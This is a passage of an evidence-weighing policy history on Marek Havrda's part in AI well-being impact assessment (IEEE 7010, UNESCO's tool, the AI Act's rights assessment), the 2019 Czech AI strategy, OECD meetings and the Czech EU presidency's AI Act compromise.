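He also suggests using virtual reality to let people experience the consequences of a plan in advance. This fits badly with his concern about uncertainty, because a vivid simulation can make one possible future look like the only one. His examples of films that already do something similar, *An Inconvenient Truth* and a video calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, are both campaigning films. An assembly that relied on a single model would also adopt that model's assumptions. Havrda mentions this problem only briefly, as a technical hurdle. Showing members several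 simulations based on different assumptions would help.

In a short post from January 2021, *AI compass towards well-being*, Havrda (2021) proposes directing public research money towards automating the tasks where this would do most for well-being, because economics has been the main driver of automation. He cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that the pandemic's harm to well-being was worth more than three times the loss in GDP. The figure is rough because McKinsey based it on how much money people would need to make up for feeling less happy. Even a much smaller figure would suggest that GDP misses a lot. The post doesn't explain how to rank the tasks, and automating a miserable job improves a worker's life only if the worker can find a better one.

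### The IEEE standard

Havrda and Rakova built their method on IEEE 7010, a guide to assessing how AI affects well-being. IEEE (2020) published it on 1 May 2020 as a "recommended practice", which developers are not obliged to follow. The guide already included consultation, a dashboard, data collection and repeated improvement. Havrda and Rakova added the link to the eight principles, the shared testing system and the emphasis on comparison groups. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who were members of the group that developed the standard, presented it in their paper *IEEE 7010* as initial guidance for more rigorous work.

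According to Prague Summit, Havrda co-authored the standard. IEEE's page names only the working group's chair, Laura Musikanski, so it neither confirms nor contradicts this. The Happiness Alliance, which Musikanski directs, mentions that Rakova was active in the group, but it lists Havrda only as the author of the essay on citizens' assemblies. He certainly followed IEEE's work, since he and Olga Afanasjeva are among the commenters in *EADv2 Feedback*, IEEE's collection of responses to a draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, its broader guide to AI ethics. He also took part in a December 2020 discussion on AI and happiness that Musikanski had co-founded. His co-authorship is plausible, but the claim rests on his own biography, and how much of the text he wrote is unknown.

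IEEE lists the standard as active. IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative* describes a programme to continue the work, with new measures, practical guides and pilot projects.

### UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment

Impact assessment is also part of an international agreement, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted it on 23 November 2021. Ethical impact assessment is the first of the Recommendation's areas for policy action.

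GoodAI (2021) reported that Havrda had contributed to the text for a year and a half, through regional consultations and by supporting the joint European Commission position. The company credited him with helping to strengthen the language on human agency and civil freedoms, and with contributions that led to the call for ethical impact assessments. But according to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021), 24 independent experts prepared the first draft, and about 300 people representing 102 member states and 49 observers took part in the negotiations that followed. Because GoodAI was describing its own employee, its account is weak evidence that the call would have been missing without him.

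Prague Summit credits Havrda with leading the development of the assessment method, which GoodAI's announcement doesn't mention. He is unlikely to have led the work to the end, because UNESCO was still developing the tool in 2022, according to ITU's *WSIS Action Line C10*, and by then he had joined the Czech government. The finished tool, UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), names no individual authors in its opening pages. Its bibliography lists other work on impact assessment but not Havrda and Rakova's paper. He may have led an early stage, but UNESCO's documents don't show it.

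UNESCO designed the tool mainly for officials who buy AI systems. They first ask whether the project needs AI, and they must rule out social scoring and mass surveillance. Then they go through UNESCO's principles, recording what safeguards exist and what good or harm the system might do. For each possible harm, they rate how serious it is, how many people it would affect and for how long, how easily those people could recover, and how likely it is. They review the assessment regularly once the system is in use.

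Like the 2020 method, this involves consulting people and repeating the exercise, but it uses ratings for scoring, whereas Havrda and Rakova wanted measurements. UNESCO acknowledges that the ratings depend partly on "the arbitrary judgement of project teams". One team might rate 3 extra minutes of reading a day as a minor benefit and another as a high one, depending on how much they thought it would improve children's lives and for how long. But ratings are much cheaper than a comparison of two cities, and they require officials to consider how much an effect matters, which can't be determined from the number of minutes alone.

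ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* lists the assessment as one of two key tools for a network of experts who advise governments on UNESCO's recommendation. It is unclear how many governments completed one in 2025 or 2026. UNESCO encourages governments to publish their assessments but lets them decide.

### The AI Act's fundamental rights assessment

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires some assessments. Article 27, as adopted in 2024, applies to public bodies and private providers of public services that use most kinds of high-risk AI. It also applies to companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using such a system, they must describe how and how often they will use it, whom it is likely to affect and what harm it could do to those people's rights. They must also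 plan for human oversight, complaints and what to do if the harm occurs. They must then report the results to a supervisory authority. The duty had not yet taken effect in late 2026.

The Act is binding, unlike Havrda and Rakova's voluntary system, but it requires far less evidence. An organisation has to update its assessment when circumstances change, though it doesn't have to measure any effects on people or use a comparison group. It can also leave out benefits, since the assessment is about risks to rights. Company X would probably not have to assess its assistant under Article 27, because the duty falls on certain organisations that use high-risk systems, and the assistant's users would be parents at home.

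## Havrda's part in Czech, EU and OECD policy

The Czech government adopted a national AI strategy on 7 May 2019, when Havrda had been working on AI policy at GoodAI for about three years. Official documents show fairly clearly which institutions prepared the strategy, but they don't show that Havrda took part.

### How the 2019 strategy came about

The Office of the Government first commissioned a study from the Czech Technical University in Prague and two institutes connected with the Czech Academy of Sciences, the Technology Centre and the Institute of State and Law. In *Analysis of the Development Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Czech Republic*, Faťun, Kučera and colleagues (2018) found that public AI research was strong but kept losing good people to private companies and attracted few foreign scientists. They expected automation to have a large effect on Czech jobs because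 so much of the work was manual.

They also cited a model by the consultancy Deloitte in which the economy grows by 3.9% a year for 16 years. This rate is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, since it depends on companies using the full potential for automation and every worker adapting.

Havrda is not one of the study's 14 named authors. People from government, business and universities commented on the unfinished study at a workshop. The summary report doesn't name them, so he may or may not have attended.

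The government then gave the Ministry of Industry and Trade until 30 April 2019 to write a strategy. In its acknowledgements, the government's *Národní strategie umělé inteligence v České republice* thanks academics and companies from three expert platforms (Prague.ai, AICZECHIA and the Confederation of Industry's Platform for AI), along with ministries, the Academy of Sciences and "other individuals", without naming any person.

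The seven chapters follow the EU's plan for AI, partly so that Czech projects could get EU money. Most goals have deadlines in 2021, 2027 or 2035.

| Chapter | Who leads | Main aims |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Ministry of Industry and Trade | A European centre of excellence in Prague; keeping and attracting researchers |
| Funding | Ministry of Industry and Trade | Grants, start-ups, investment in automation by small firms |
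| Industry, services and public administration | Ministry of Industry and Trade | Access to government data; AI in companies, health care and transport |
| Education | Ministry of Education | Retraining, new degrees in AI, computing skills in schools |
| Labour | Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs | Preparing the welfare system; help for people and regions that automation threatens |
| Law and ethics | Office of the Government | Removing legal obstacles; protecting rights and privacy |
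| International cooperation | Office of the Government | A stronger voice in the EU and OECD; AI as a theme of the 2022 EU presidency |

### Labour, law and the "global race"

By the 2018 study's estimate, technology could take over some of the skills of 1.3 million Czech employees within five years and of almost 3.4 million within 30. But the drafters doubted that the total number of jobs would fall, because new jobs should replace the old ones. They worried more about the transition, which could deepen problems in poor regions and would also hit the middle class.

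By 2021 the government was to study shorter working hours at some stages of life, define the legal position of people who work through online platforms, and look for other revenue to replace lost taxes and insurance contributions. It also wanted to know how the tax system could fund more public service jobs with lower taxes on work.

This overlaps with Havrda and Millership's 2018 post, which discussed falling tax revenue from wages and paid work such as talking to the elderly. But anyone who expects machines to replace workers will soon worry about taxes on wages, and the strategy omits the pair's most distinctive proposal, a higher rate of value-added tax on goods made with little human labour. The strategy's drafters were also much less pessimistic about jobs than Havrda and Millership.

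The chapter on law and ethics is mostly about making the law friendlier to AI while protecting people's rights. The first tasks included finding laws that obstruct research, working out who is liable when a system that keeps learning causes harm, and possibly making insurance compulsory. The government would also consider "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. By 2027, industries were to have their own ethical codes.

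One of the 2027 goals, a single system for assessing the effects of laws and ethical rules, is close to Havrda's speciality. But the system is meant to support AI research, Czech competitiveness and cybersecurity, and would largely assess how rules affect AI, while Havrda wanted to assess AI's effects on people. The drafters ask elsewhere for continuous evaluation of AI's effects on society, work and life, but give no measures for it. The few numerical targets concern things like journal articles and technology-transfer projects.

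The strategy's drafters warn that if Europe fails in the "global race for technological dominance", Europe and the Czech Republic could lose up to half of their value added, mainly in the car industry. GoodAI's workshops had dealt with a different danger, that developers might neglect safety to win a race. The strategy doesn't discuss that danger or AGI. When the prime minister, Andrej Babiš, promises safety in his foreword, he is referring to driverless cars, robots and autonomous weapons.

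### Did Havrda contribute?

GoodAI Research and GoodAI Applied appear in an appendix that maps Czech AI businesses. The Confederation of Industry approached thousands of organisations for this mapping, and 50 companies took part. The entry probably shows only that GoodAI answered a survey.

Havrda's biographies don't mention the Czech strategy either. Prague Summit credits him with work for UNESCO, the OECD and IEEE, and GoodAI's farewell post adds a European Commission report on humans and societies in the age of AI. Biographies tend to overstate people's work rather than understate it, so this omission is better evidence against a major role than the absence of his name from a document in which contributors are thanked anonymously.

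Havrda could have had a smaller part. The Legislative Council was one of the bodies meant to help carry out the chapter on law, and he sat on the board that advises it on impact assessments. He could also have sent comments through one of the three platforms. No document shows that he contributed in either way.

The Institute of State and Law has a much clearer claim to influence. Its lawyers worked on the 2018 study, which recommended a centre to keep assessing how laws affect AI. Krausová writes in *Czech Republic's AI Observatory and Forum* that the government made this recommendation one of the strategy's short-term goals. The institute also became joint leader of the chapter on law.

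The centre, called the AI Observatory and Forum, opened on 10 February 2020, and Krausová, who co-wrote the study, organised its work. Its independent experts follow AI research and law, look for legal obstacles and advise the government, which doesn't have to follow their advice. Its launch announcement doesn't name the experts, and Krausová doesn't mention Havrda. The centre met one of the strategy's goals on time and was still active in July 2025, according to an entry in the OECD's policy database, *AI Observatory and Forum* (2025).

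### What became of the strategy

Zaza (2020), in *AI policy in the Czech Republic*, labelled the strategy "Strong business focus, welcoming towards foreign investment". The label is fair, because the Ministry of Industry and Trade leads the whole strategy and three of its seven chapters, and even the chapter on law is partly about legal certainty for investors.

It is harder to establish whether the strategy worked. Cedefop's *National artificial intelligence strategy of the Czech Republic*, a record kept by the EU's agency for vocational training, lists its 2024 status as "completed", but a completed strategy may not have met its goals. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* used a 2024 survey and interviews to track what governments had done under the EU plan. This kind of evidence is useful for checking whether governments did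 what they had promised, but much less useful for finding out whether those actions helped anyone.

The government consulted the public on an update in 2023 and replaced the strategy in 2024 with the *Národní strategie umělé inteligence České republiky 2030*. As of 2026, Lukáš Kačena, the government commissioner for AI, coordinates AI policy across ministries, including strategy, regulation and support for research.

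In the March presentation *AI jako priorita vlády*, Kačena (2026) listed weak support for AI research, talented people leaving the country, and slow adoption of AI by companies and the state. The 2019 strategy was supposed to improve all three, and in 2018 Faťun and colleagues had already called the loss of researchers the greatest weakness of public research. These problems might have been worse without the strategy, but this is difficult to test because Havrda and Rakova's comparison groups would be hard to arrange for a whole country.

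The state's use of AI is uneven. In April, Kačena (2026) presented a survey of 25 public bodies, *Mapování aktuálního stavu AI ve veřejné správě*. Eleven had internal rules for AI, nine were preparing them and five had none.

### Paris and Brussels, 2020

Havrda's work abroad is better documented. In February 2020 he attended the first meeting of the OECD Network of Experts on AI in Paris, as one of 67 representatives of governments, companies, universities and international bodies. The network's tasks were to put principles for trustworthy AI into practice, classify AI systems, and advise on data about AI trends.

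Havrda worked on the first and presented a paper with GoodAI's plan for practical AI governance. He told GoodAI that he had recommended methods "already used in the social sciences" to monitor how AI affects well-being and fundamental freedoms, including unintended effects. Developers could start using them in pilot projects. This is the main idea of his paper with Rakova from the same year, so it is reasonable to treat the plan as largely his, although GoodAI presented it as the company's. What the OECD did with it is unknown.

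His status at the meeting is also a little unclear. GoodAI's *AI Policy and Society* says in its headline that the company "Represents the Czech Republic", while the OECD's profile of Havrda lists him under "Business". The OECD's label is safer to use because the OECD decided who belonged to which group. Havrda attended as an expert from a Czech company, which doesn't show that he spoke for the Czech government.

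That same month, he organised a workshop in Brussels with the City of Prague and Yale University ethicist Wendell Wallach. It was one of several meetings to prepare an international congress on AI governance in Prague. Officials from at least five European Commission departments attended, as did experts from member states and civil society. The main speakers joined by video: Yampolskiy, who had judged GoodAI's race contest; Yolanda Lannquist of the think tank The Future Society; and John Havens, who led IEEE's work on AI ethics.

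GoodAI's *Report from the Expert Workshop on International Governance of AI* (2020) describes a discussion about combining binding law, which authorities can enforce, with voluntary rules, which are easier to change. Participants preferred standards from outside bodies such as IEEE to industry self-regulation, which they thought often failed. Two years earlier, GoodAI had given a prize to Worley's plan for industry self-regulation.

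They also wanted to measure the effects of AI and of the rules that govern it. A city could try out a new AI system and a new regulation together and see what each did, though if it introduced both on the same day, nobody could tell which had caused a change.

The emphasis on measurement sounds like Havrda, but participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard without revealing who said it. He did help to choose the subject and bring the officials together. The congress itself was planned for April 2020 at Prague's National Museum. Because of the pandemic, the organisers postponed it to May 2021 and eventually held two online events instead, according to the World Technology Network's *International Congress for the Governance of Artifical Intelligence (ICGAI)*.

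### The Czech presidency and the AI Act

Havrda became deputy minister a few months before the Czech Republic took over the presidency of the EU Council, where ministers from the member states negotiate laws. The country holding the six-month presidency chairs most of the meetings and drafts compromises. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021. IAPP's *Upcoming Czech presidency prioritizing digital approach* reported that Ivan Bartoš, the deputy prime minister for digitalisation, wanted the member states' governments to agree on a common position by the end of 2022. The governments could then negotiate with the European Parliament.

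The Czech negotiators had a third compromise text ready in September and a fourth by 1 November, while members of the Parliament wanted more time, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022). Ministers approved the common position on 6 December, with Bartoš in the chair and all member states in support.

The Commission's draft had covered software built with machine learning, logic-based methods or statistics. The ministers removed statistics so that the law would not apply to simple programs. They extended the ban on social scoring from public authorities to companies. The draft already excluded purely military systems, and the ministers added defence and national security to that exclusion. They also added life and health insurance to the list of high-risk uses, which led to the final Act's requirement that insurers assess effects on fundamental rights.

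Another change narrowed the meaning of "high-risk". Under the Commission's draft, any AI system used for a listed purpose, such as recruitment, had to meet strict requirements. The Czech compromise exempted systems whose output is "purely accessory" to a human decision. A program that tidies the layout of job applications would probably be exempt, but one that ranks the applicants would not.

Czech industry wanted a wider exemption. The Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic's *Open letter on the proposed regulation of artificial intelligence* (2022) came from its Platform for AI, one of the three that had helped with the 2019 strategy. The platform asked the government to put quality before speed and argued that a system should count as high-risk only if its output "significantly determines" what a person decides. Ranking software might then be exempt too, as long as a recruiter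 made the final choice. But a recruiter with 500 applications may read only the top 20, in which case the other 480 are rejected on the ranking alone.

The Confederation also objected to the rules for general-purpose AI, systems that people can use for many tasks. France, which held the presidency before the Czechs, had proposed that developers of such systems meet some of the high-risk requirements if the systems could serve a high-risk purpose. The Czech text kept this idea and left the details for the Commission to decide later. The Confederation argued that developers can't predict hundreds or thousands of uses, so the duties should fall on whoever chooses the purpose.

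But that company may know little about how the system works. The Confederation replied that developers have a commercial interest in helping their customers, which is true of ordinary technical questions but less so when an honest answer would reveal a fault. The ministers voted six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and their solution did not last. The final Act places duties directly on the developers of general-purpose models.

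None of these changes can be traced to Havrda. GoodAI had expected his work to include digital governance along with climate and environment, so he may well have dealt with the Act. But Bartoš led on it in public, and *Česko v digitální Evropě*, a newsletter from the Czech government's European digital policy department, credits "Czech diplomats" with the compromise. The Confederation addressed its letter to Bartoš, to the industry minister and to Havrda's own minister, Mikuláš Bek. A presidency also has to write a text that other governments will accept, so it is hard to identify any one official's ideas in the result.

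Havrda spoke a week after the vote at a forum on AI ethics in Prague, which the presidency hosted under UNESCO's patronage. *The Czernin Palace hosted the Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs, quotes him on AI's "enormous potential" to help with problems such as climate change. He added that governments had to ensure people used it "in accordance with general ethical standards", and praised the forum for letting ministers and experts share concrete practices.

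Almost any minister there could have made that statement, and it doesn't mention measurement, AGI or races. Measurement did come up elsewhere that day. GoodAI's *Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reported that Rosa, Havrda's former employer, joined a panel on ethical impact assessment to give the view of private companies.
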